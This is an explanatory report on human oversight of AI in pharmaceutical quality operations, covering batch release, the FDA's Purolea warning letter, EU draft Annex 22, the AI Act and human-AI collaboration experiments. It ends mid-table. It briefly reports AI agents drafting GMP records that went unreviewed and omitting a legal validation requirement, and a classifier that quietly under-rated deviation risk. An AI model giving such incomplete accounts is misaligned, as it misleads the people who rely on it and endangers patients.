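# Human-in-the-loop decisions in quality operations: using AI to inform expert judgement

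## Quality decisions and the ways AI can inform them

Quality operations is the work of checking products, processes and records against requirements, and acting when they fall short. Examples include inspecting a circuit board, investigating why a tablet press drifted, and reviewing a suspicious payment for compliance. AI systems now supply part of the evidence for many decisions in this work. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the AI supplies an input and a qualified person, the reviewer, makes each decision. How well this works depends on the input and how the reviewer uses it.

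### A batch after a temperature alarm

A manufacturer might import a batch of medicine into the European Union with a label that requires storage between 2 and 8 °C. If the truck arrives with a data logger showing two days at 34 °C, someone has to decide whether to release the batch for sale, test it further or destroy it.

The industry calls this a temperature excursion, and it is fairly ordinary. *Handling Temperature Excursions and the Role of Stability Data*, an article by the consultant Claude Ammann in Pharmaceutical Outsourcing, uses the same 34 °C example and puts the rate at 1 to 5% of transport events. That figure is rough because Ammann gathered it at conferences and from unnamed sources.

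Batch release is the whole sequence of checking how the company made and tested a batch, certifying it, and moving it into saleable stock. In the EU, the decision to release a batch belongs to a Qualified Person, an expert who answers for each batch. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires a Qualified Person to certify every batch before sale and, for an imported batch, to take storage and transport conditions into account. In the United States, the decision belongs to the quality unit, the people in the company legally authorized to approve or reject materials, procedures and batches. eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) sets out their powers. Both texts are part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making medicines.

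The excursion is a deviation, a departure from an approved procedure or limit. Staff must record it and, where it matters, investigate. The Qualified Person then has several records to consider: the temperature trace, the batch record (equipment, materials, weights, test results, who performed and who checked each significant step) and the stability data, which show how the product ages. The stability data rarely show the effect of an excursion directly because, as the Pharmaceutical Outsourcing article points out, stability studies usually take their first measurement after a month, while a transport lasts a few days. Somebody has to work out from the longer studies what two days at 34 °C would do. A mathematical model can help by relating each temperature to the time a product can spend there before too much of it degrades. Earlier excursions and the batch's remaining shelf life also matter.

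US rules give companies less discretion. According to the eCFR text, a company may not salvage medicines for sale if an accident or equipment failure has subjected them to extremes of temperature. If it is unclear whether this happened, the company needs laboratory evidence that the medicines meet their standards and evidence from an inspection of the premises that they were not exposed to the improper storage conditions. The decision can therefore depend largely on whether the medicine itself got hot or only the temperature sensor did.

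Releasing a faulty batch and rejecting a good one are both expensive mistakes. A heat-damaged medicine may contain less active ingredient, and some of the breakdown products may be toxic. If a fault is found after release, the company has to recall the batch. In February 2026, for example, Accord Healthcare recalled a single batch of carmustine, a cancer drug, because of an out-of-specification test result (Community Pharmacy England, *MHRA Class 2 Medicines Recall*, 2026). Companies also destroy good batches because they lack the data to show that they are sound.

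Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) follows the batch decision and consists of the changes that fix a problem and stop it recurring. Here that might mean a better container or another route. Regulators also examine this step. In a letter to Tower Laboratories, the US medicines regulator objected that the company had blamed failing stability results on packaging defects without showing how the defects caused them, and had not opened a CAPA (FDA, 2025).

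### What an AI can supply

An AI could enter this case at several points, and its output could take any of these forms:

- A score, such as a 93% probability that the batch will still meet its specification at expiry.
- A flag on a record that needs attention. This is often a score with a cut-off that somebody chose earlier.
- A ranking, for example of past deviations by their similarity to this one.
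- A draft of the deviation report, with a proposed root cause.
- A recommended action: release the batch, or change the carrier.

Most of these already have counterparts in medicines manufacturing. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes models that use measurements taken during production to predict how a product will dissolve, image models that detect cracks and particles in injectable products, and language tools that group similar deviations and suggest CAPAs.

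The forms of AI input differ in how much of the decision is made before the reviewer gets involved. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) recounts an older scheme that splits automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A score is part of the second stage, and a recommended action is part of the third.

In practice, the boundary between informing a decision and making it is blurred. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, mention a European Court of Justice ruling, *SCHUFA*, that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision. Something similar can happen in a factory. If the warehouse releases every batch that scores above 90%, the model and whoever chose that threshold make the decision together, and the person pressing the button adds very little.

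### From no AI to full automation

Engineers have long ranked these possibilities by level of automation. *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, lists ten levels. At the first, the system offers no help. At the second it offers a full set of options, at the third a shortlist, and at the fourth a single suggestion. At the fifth it acts if the user approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the user vetoes in time. At the seventh it acts first and then informs the user. At the eighth it informs the user only on request, and at the ninth only if the system itself selects the event for reporting. At the tenth it acts with no human involvement.

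Baum and Laux argue that the important break in this ladder is in the middle, between approval and veto. They reserve "human in the loop" for processes that can't produce an output without a person's approval. A batch that stays in quarantine until a Qualified Person signs is one example. When the process runs without approval but a person can redirect it, they call the arrangement "human on the loop", which amounts to human supervision of an automated process. An example is a camera line that ejects circuit boards while an operator watches, ready to stop it.

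Supervision also varies with timing. The operator may watch live. An engineer may read the log each week and adjust the settings, which improves next week's boards but not those already with customers. Or someone may set the limits in advance and revise them as results come in. For Baum and Laux, supervision is live if the person can still act before the output takes effect, so a check at the end of the day counts if the goods are still on the dock.

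Selective automation mixes these arrangements by letting the AI decide cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to people. On one inspection line, for example, a person can decide on the doubtful circuit boards while the AI handles the easy ones alone. The same employee may also have different roles in different processes, such as approving every batch in one and supervising an inspection machine in another.

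For tasks with a lot of uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advised that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action. That advice was written for aviation more than twenty years ago, but Romero-Obon and colleagues describe a similar approach in medicines companies, where AI makes recommendations in batch release and deviation management and people make the final decision.

Shneiderman objects to the ladder because it implies that more automation always means less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that a good design can score high on both. For instance, an inspection camera could measure every solder joint automatically and still let the inspector replay the image, change the threshold and overrule the result. He warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control, since people working without automation also make deadly mistakes.

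Practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human-in-the-loop is the default today, and many expected a move towards supervision as confidence in the systems grows. One participant, in defence surveillance, could not make that move because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do. Batch release in the EU is similarly constrained for as long as the law requires a Qualified Person's certificate.

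### How much judgement is in "the human decides"

Two Qualified Persons might use the same AI differently when deciding whether to release a batch that got too warm. One reads the temperature trace and the stability data and writes down a provisional view before opening the AI's recommendation. The other opens the recommendation first, sees "release", skims the report for anything alarming and signs. In both cases a person must approve the batch before release, and the register shows the same signature, so an outsider reading it could not tell the two reviews apart.

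*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" mostly makes systems sound safer than anyone has shown them to be. It suggests asking instead whether the AI helps a person decide, or the AI decides and a person steps in now and then. It also matters whether the AI's suggestion comes before or after the person has formed their own view, and whether the AI acts unless somebody stops it.

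Baum and Laux add a useful test, which is whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A Qualified Person with the raw trace and the stability studies could, but an inspector who sees a board only through an AI-coloured overlay might not. If not, it is hard to call that inspector an independent check on the AI. The distinction is not sharp, because years of working with a model may also shape what an expert notices.

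Existing rules already allow people to do less of the work. For certain production steps, US rules normally require one person to do the work and another to check it. If automated equipment does the step, the eCFR text permits a single person, who checks that the equipment performed properly. This arrangement may be perfectly good, but the remaining person is doing a different job, and a company would want to know how well they do it. Under the draft EU rules on AI in medicines manufacturing, companies should also monitor the training and consistent performance of an operator who uses a model's output, as they would for any manual process, according to ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*.

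### Why inform experts instead of replacing them

Three reasons usually support the arrangement, and each one rests on assumptions that may fail in a particular plant.

One argument for leaving the decision to a person is that a person can be held accountable, whereas nobody can discipline a model or strike it off a register. *Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016), from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, states that the certifying Qualified Person "takes responsibility" for ensuring that the company made and checked each batch lawfully. This argument holds only if the accountable person has the time, information and authority to refuse. Otherwise, the company has someone to blame but patients are no better protected. Wilson and colleagues cite a harsher criticism from the researcher Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shirk responsibility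 for the harm.

The expert also knows things that nobody gave the model. For example, the warehouse manager may have mentioned on the phone that the logger was lying on the dashboard in the sun while the pallets stayed cold. Such knowledge helps only if it exists reasonably often, bears on the decision, and the expert recognises when it should outweigh the model's output. Recognising this is a separate skill, and an expert who overrules the AI on every hunch will reject good outputs as well as bad ones.

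Finally, an AI and an inspector may make different mistakes. Suppose that among 50 defective items the AI misses 5 and the inspector, working alone, misses 10. If the misses are unrelated, only about one item gets past both. This estimate assumes that the same items aren't hard for both (a faint crack may be) and that the inspector judges independently, since an inspector who always copies the AI will miss the same 5. It also assumes a sensible rule for disagreements. If either can reject an item, fewer defects escape, but more good items are wrongly rejected. Wilson and colleagues caution that different strengths do not automatically produce better joint decisions.

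### Counting the errors

Testing any of this requires a way to count mistakes. The invented figures below are for 1,000 items passing through one inspection step, where the judge could be a person, an AI or both together.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defective items | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good items | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The defect detection rate is the share of defective items that the inspection catches, which is 45 out of 50, or 90%. A false reject is a good item that the inspection rejects. There are 38 of these, or 4% of the good items. Balanced accuracy is 93%, the average of the share of defective items caught (90%) and the share of good items passed (96%).

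Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be higher here, at 95.7%, but an inspector who passed everything without looking would score 95%. That inspector's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the average of 0% on defective items and 100% on sound ones. Balanced accuracy weighs the two kinds of error equally, though, and a factory often shouldn't. For example, passing a cracked vial of an injectable medicine is usually much worse than scrapping a sound one.

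The share of rejected items that are actually defective also depends on how common defects are. In the table, it is a little over half. If defects were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, it would be only about one in ten. The FAA standard describes the same effect in alarms. When the event is rare, even a very sensitive system produces false alarms, and users who get too many of them start to ignore the system or turn it off.

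A confidence score is a number the model attaches to an output to express how likely it is to be correct. Scores are calibrated if, over many cases, they match how often the outputs are correct, so about 90% of outputs scored at 90% are correct. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A model that gave every item in the table a 95% chance of being good would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find defects.

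The remaining terms describe the reviewer. Overreliance is accepting AI outputs that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting outputs that are right. They need separate counts because a reviewer who accepts everything has no underreliance but the worst possible overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It can lead to two kinds of error, which the FAA standard calls omission and commission. An omission occurs when the AI raises no flag and the Qualified Person therefore never notices the two days at 34 °C. A commission occurs when the Qualified Person sees the two days on the temperature trace but releases the batch because the AI recommended it.

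## What regulators require of the person who decides

### The Purolea letter

On 2 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic medicines in Livonia, Michigan. The agency sends warning letters when it finds significant violations, and it expects a written answer. According to BioSpace, this one appears to be the first to deal explicitly with AI in medicines manufacturing.

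According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm used AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the templates staff follow for every batch. Nobody at the firm adequately reviewed these documents. Inspectors also found that the firm had distributed medicines without first validating its processes, that is, gathering evidence that each process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The owner said she had not known the law required this, because the AI agent never told her.

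The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c) for the documents. This rule makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a medicine's identity, strength, quality or purity. It is decades older than language models, but because it concerns approval, it applies equally to a draft from an employee, a consultant or a program. The agency cited 21 CFR 211.100 for the missing validation and gave the owner's answer as an example of overreliance on AI.

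Reviewing AI outputs would not have been enough to prevent the validation failure. Someone who read every document might have corrected a wrong test limit, but the agent never mentioned that the law requires process validation. Only a reviewer who already knew of this requirement, or who worked from an independent list of requirements, would have noticed that it was missing.

Purolea would probably have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and did not test its ingredients properly. Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. It was also selling unapproved medicines for shingles and genital herpes. James Boiani, a lawyer who specialises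 in FDA matters, told BioSpace that he saw the letter as a traditional enforcement action over missing quality oversight, except that the firm had replaced people with software. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a well-run plant whose quality unit approved one AI-drafted procedure too quickly.

The firm had stopped making medicines by the time of the letter. The FDA wrote that if the firm resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This requirement is wider than 211.22(c), which covers procedures and specifications, because it also includes outputs such as a ranking of past deviations or a suggestion to resample a tank. The agency supported it with a general provision of the medicines statute, under which a product counts as adulterated if its manufacture does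 not conform to GMP. The letter addresses one firm and creates no new rule for others.

Michael Davis, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, later stated this requirement in general terms. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes his remarks from the trade publication Inside Health Policy. Davis called AI a legitimate aid in GMP work, provided that an expert from the quality unit reviews, clears and authorises any AI agent's output before anyone acts on it. He said the agency would treat overreliance, meaning the use of AI in place of expert judgement, as a GMP violation. RAPS (2026), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that Davis became the centre's permanent head in September, so this is probably still the centre's position.

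Requiring a person to clear an action before it happens is human-in-the-loop in the narrow sense that Baum and Laux give the term. Taken literally, this requirement would stop a company from letting an AI agent act while a person only watches. It is less clear whether it also applies to a camera that ejects cracked tablets, because Davis spoke of AI agents and US rules already accept a single human check on some automated production steps.

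### The human in the EU's draft Annex 22

European regulators have tried to define the reviewer's role in advance. *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from July 2025, is a proposed AI annex to the EU's GMP guide. The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, a scheme through which medicines inspectorates in and beyond Europe align their standards. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) points out that manufacturers outside the EU would also have to follow it if they export there.

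The draft covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, so they do not learn while in use, and deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. The draft therefore excludes generative AI, including large language models, from every critical use, even if a person checks each output. In non-critical work, a company may use a language model if qualified staff take responsibility for whether its outputs suit the purpose.

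The EU draft doesn't mention agents, as Drapeau notes, so their status depends on their components. If Purolea's agents ran on language models, they would count as generative AI. Under the FDA's letter, a firm could let such an agent draft a master production record, as long as the quality unit reviews and clears it. Under the EU draft, the firm would first have to argue that writing the record is a non-critical task, which is difficult because the record contains the instructions for making every batch.

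For models that the draft does allow in critical work, several clauses concern people directly.

Section 3.3 requires companies to monitor operators who use a model's output as they would any manual process, if the company has tested the model less thoroughly than it otherwise would. In that case, the company's description of the model's intended use should also include the operator's responsibility. An expert in the process has to be responsible for that description, and the company has to approve it before the final tests begin. If a company tests a model in full, the wording of section 3.3 does not require any special monitoring of the person who uses it.

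Under Section 4.3, a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If inspectors catch 90% of defective vials and pass 96% of good ones, a model that replaces them should have to match or exceed both rates. Applying this standard requires measuring the inspectors' performance, which Drapeau argues most organisations have never done.

It is also hard to say what a model replaces when it only advises. A model that catches 85% of defects would fail as a substitute for those inspectors, but it could still help them if it catches many defects that they miss. The clause sets its standard for the model alone, so a company that wants to justify using a model this way would also need to measure how well the inspectors perform with it.

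Under section 9, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction during testing, where applicable, and the model should have a threshold so that it makes predictions only when suitable. Where the score is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided". Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, interprets the threshold as determining which cases reach a person. Setting it is part of choosing which decisions to automate. The threshold protects only against errors the model makes with low confidence, and a model can also make errors with high confidence.

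Section 10.5 covers operators who make decisions with the help of a less-tested model. The company should keep records of this work. Depending on how critical the process is and how far the company has tested the model, it may also have to review or test every output according to a written procedure. This requirement is more conditional than the FDA's. The European Commission's summary of the annex, in *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, likewise refers to procedures for human review "when necessary".

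### Less testing of the model, more control of the reviewer

Bhandari and Drapeau both interpret sections 3.3 and 10.5 to mean that a company may do less to prove that the model works if it does more to prove that the reviewer performs well.

Suppose a plant can tolerate missing 1% of defective items. If thorough testing shows that the model misses no more than 1%, the model meets the target by itself. If the plant has tested it only enough to show that it misses no more than 10%, the reviewer has to catch 90% of the defects the model missed, because 10% × 10% = 1%. The plant then has to demonstrate that catch rate on items the AI has marked as free of defects. A reviewer who catches 90% of defects when working alone may do considerably worse on these items.

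Bhandari considers this the harder part, since most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. A company that puts a reviewer after the model to reduce validation work may instead take on the more difficult problem of qualifying and testing the reviewer.

Even careful case-by-case review is likely to miss some kinds of errors. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool read deviation reports, asked the person reporting a few questions, and proposed a risk class and content for the CAPA. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company later compared several months of results by site, it found that one site's deviations had all been classified as medium or low risk, though some should have been high. The model had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging,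 and it gave lower scores to reports that lacked words such as "sterile".

This is one consultant's account of one client, but the mechanism is plausible, and it shows a limit to reducing testing because a person reviews the output. Other parts of the draft address the problem better than section 10.5 does. Section 3.2 gives geographical site as an example of a subgroup, section 5.1 requires test data from all subgroups, and section 10.4 requires regular checks that incoming data still resemble the data the company designed the model for. The protection against this error was therefore mostly testing and monitoring, and a company that had cut back on them because a person approves each output would have weakened that protection. Bhandari's client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

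### Whether to keep language models out of critical work

The consultation on the draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Many respondents objected to the ban on generative AI. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that they wanted a risk-based approach that accounts for the intended use and how critical it is, rather than a categorical ban on a technology.

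EMA responded by holding a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was an open session with experts from industry, universities and regulators. On the second, the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private. The event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists EMA's questions. Many concern guardrails, which are controls around a model intended to prevent, detect or contain bad outputs such as fabricated data. EMA asked what level and form of human oversight a company would still need once it had guardrails, and whether that oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. The agency planned a report with the experts' input.

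Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, described the drafting group's choice in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). The group has to decide whether the text can move away from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic and focus instead on the model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a company can reduce the risks.

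A good argument for that change is that determinism is a poor measure of safety. A model that misses the same faint crack every time is deterministic. A company can also set a language model to choose the most likely next word at each step, which removes most of the variation between answers without making them more accurate. Drapeau adds that medicines manufacturers already control processes that naturally vary. Tests that measure a medicine's potency on living cells don't give exactly the same result every time. People vary even more, and manufacturers manage that under GMP through training, procedures, monitoring and named responsibility.

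The arguments for keeping the exclusion are more about what a company can find out about the model than about its randomness. Language models fit the draft's other controls badly, for instance because a supplier may change the model without the manufacturer noticing. Human review is also a weaker check than it appears. Drapeau, who doubts that the ban will survive, concedes that a reviewer sees a finished text with no reliable trace of how the model produced it, and that a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. EMA asked about uses where a fault is hard to detect but would seriously affect patients. Human review protects patients least there, because the reviewer has to notice the fault. EMA also asked whether the necessary guardrails might become so laborious in some uses that companies should not use the systems there.

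Whether EMA keeps its ban on language models in critical uses seems to matter, though Drapeau concludes that it does not because a qualified person has to make the decision either way. While the ban stands, a manufacturer cannot use a language model for critical tasks, even with excellent evidence that its reviewers catch the model's errors. If EMA drops the ban, whether a manufacturer can use one will depend on that evidence, which most companies do not yet have.

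The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the group to send a final text to the European Commission. *Final Minutes* (EMA, 2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, gives early 2027 as the target for publication. The dates are compatible if the first refers to delivery and the second to the Commission's publication. Until the final version is published, the exclusion and the clauses on operators are proposals, and a manufacturer planning a system now has to allow for their being adopted or not.

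### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, and people often cite its Article 14 as the source of a duty to keep a human in the loop. The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers (roughly, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. In proportion to the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

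- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither this article nor Article 14 requires a person to approve each output. Having someone supervise an automatic process and able to interrupt it may satisfy Article 14, but it would not meet the FDA's demand for clearance beforehand. Article 14 comes close to specifying an amount of review only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from these systems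 before anyone acts on it.

Most AI in quality operations is not high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is by having a use listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The second is by being a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an independent assessment before sale. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* mentions machinery, toys and lifts among these products.

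An AI that decides when a lift must stop could therefore be high-risk. An AI that checks the lift maker's welds for cracks, or a camera that inspects circuit boards, generally would not be, because it stays in the factory and is not part of the product. Annex I does not list EU medicines law, so a model that advises on batch release or classifies deviations does not become high-risk under that annex. In compliance work, Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those used to detect financial fraud.

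A quality department could use a high-risk AI system without intending to, because Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. If a manufacturer followed section 3.3 of the draft GMP annex by using an AI system to score how consistently its reviewers perform, that scoring system could well be high-risk, even though the inspection model they review is not. The European Commission's classification guidelines, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes as still in draft, may clarify borderline cases.

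None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI under the product laws in Annex I. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. At EMA's June meeting, Commission staff took on the task of working out what the amendments might mean for medicines regulation.

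### How much review is enough

In its letter, the FDA requires the quality unit to review any output but does not define what counts as a review. Skimming a 40-page AI-drafted procedure could count, and so could comparing it line by line with the equipment manuals. Speakers at a Washington conference in December 2025 had already asked the agency to clarify how it would regulate AI that companies use to develop or make a product but that is not part of it (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*).

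The article in National Law Review from Boiani's law firm, Epstein Becker Green, develops this objection. Fully checking every output would use up much of the time the AI saves. A lighter check may be enough in some cases, but the FDA has not explained which ones. The people who sign may be held responsible for any violation, so they have good reason not to cut back on review even where it achieves little. The article suggests a better standard would allow less review as the tool's validated reliability rises.

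Another invented example shows why this is attractive. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs a year, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers who check everything catch 80% of the errors. Of the 500 wrong outputs, 100 get through. A better model that is wrong only 0.5% of the time makes 50 errors, so even without review, half as many get through. The company could then have its reviewers focus on the outputs where a mistake would do the most harm.

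This proposal depends heavily on what "validated" means. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.5%, a company needs about 600 representative test cases without an error, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. An error count also ignores severity. Fifty contaminated batches would be far worse than fifty misspelt equipment names, so for the most serious decisions even a very reliable model may not justify less review. The test results also apply only to the conditions tested. The deviation classifier in Bhandari's example may have been accurate at the sterile plant, but that was not evidence that it would be accurate in packaging.

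Section 10.5 of draft Annex 22 makes the amount of review depend on how critical the process is and how far the company has tested the model, but it gives no figures and leaves the company to justify its choice to an inspector. The FDA has published nothing as specific for manufacturing. Its draft guidance of January 2025 sets out seven steps for judging whether an AI model is credible for a defined use, as Drapeau describes. Vernessa Pollard, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told BioSpace that she expected guidance on AI in GMP within a year or two. She also expects the agency to want companies to validate their software for each GMP use, so human review would be in addition to that validation.

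Epstein Becker Green's article also suggests a voluntary programme in which the FDA would assess AI tools, much as it already qualifies certain tools for drug development. This could save manufacturers from each repeating the same basic tests, and would give a quality unit evidence to cite when it decides to review less. But a central assessment could not cover every plant's products and records, so each site would still need to test the tool on its own cases before reducing its review.

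## Choosing which decisions to inform and which to automate

### Grading the decision

Some decisions need much more review than others, so a company first has to grade the decisions an AI will affect. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) describes one method for medicines. It covers AI models that produce information for regulatory decisions about safety, effectiveness or quality, including the actions manufacturers take to comply with GMP. It excludes drug discovery and tools that make internal work more efficient without affecting patients, product quality or study results.

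The framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence will bear on the answer.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's outputs are credible in that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

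Model risk combines two ratings that a company makes separately. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be, based on the severity and probability of the harm. The FDA expects stricter acceptance criteria and more detail about the model when the risk is higher.

In the FDA's manufacturing example, an AI system examines images of every multidose vial of an injectable medicine to check the fill level. An error would have serious consequences, because a nurse might be unable to withdraw the labelled amount. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and its overall risk as medium. In the clinical example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a potentially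 life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the model has high influence and an error would have serious consequences.

The rating of the model's influence depends on whether the decision is about the batch or a single vial. Suppose 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the camera misses all of them. A random sample of 50 vials has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. The sample is still good evidence of whether the filling line has drifted, so the model has little influence on a decision about the batch. For a vial outside the sample, the model's result is the only evidence, so a company that worries about individual bad vials should probably rate the influence as high.

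A reviewer's signature doesn't reduce a model's influence on a decision unless the reviewer has other evidence. For example, if a Qualified Person deciding on an overheated batch has only the AI's shelf-life prediction, that prediction has nearly all the influence. It matters less if they also have a new laboratory result.

The framework still appears to be a draft, as the FDA's entry in the US health department's guidance portal described it in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the pace of the agency's AI policy uncertain. But the agency is still thinking along similar lines. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), an August discussion paper from the FDA's medical devices centre proposed grading generative AI devices by how independently they act and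 by the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

A risk grade helps a company decide how much evidence to gather about a model. It does not show whether a reviewer would improve on the model's decisions, which researchers have studied in many experiments.

### People with AI against the better of the two

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 370 results from 106 experiments dating from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

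*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) gives this shortfall as g = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The measure g is the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination performs at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

The results behind this average differed widely between tasks. Where people were better than the AI, combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Decision tasks showed losses on average, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed gains.

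One plausible explanation is that a person who is better than the AI at a task can more often recognise bad advice. When the AI is better, a person who overrules it is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The models in these studies are now several generations old, so the averages are a poor guide to how current systems would perform. The pattern may still matter, because AI outperforms people on more tasks as models improve.

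The design of the experiments may also have made the combinations look worse than they could be. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical participant attended one session of about 30 cases, had no practice and was not told whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants are told the correct answer after each case.

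Without feedback, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.17, but with feedback they did better by 0.12. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its outputs, with −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out, case by case, whether the AI was right.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Both positive estimates are compatible with no gain, and only 24 of the 370 results involve both explanations and feedback. None of the experiments compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so those that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways.

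Feedback is also harder to provide in a factory than in a laboratory. A retest can show within days whether a reviewer was right to reject a vial, but they may hear about a defect in a vial they passed only through a complaint months later, or never. Reviewers who learn only from retests will therefore find out about good items they rejected but learn very little about defective ones they released.

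### An experiment on selective automation

A company that automates selectively has to decide how to split cases between the AI and people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for choosing this split and tests it on fact-checking. The figures below come from the paper's August 2026 version.

Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a $20 prize. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in mid-2024. It had no internet access, and the researchers calibrated its scores.

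In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people got about 62% right, while the AI could do no better than chance. But when the AI put it below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it scored as certainly true than on those it scored at 50%.

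These results suggest a simple rule in which the AI decides when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the rest. In the second stage, a new group of participants judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table also includes the AI's accuracy when it decides everything.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---:|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
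| People, with one of three coarse probabilities | 72.5% |
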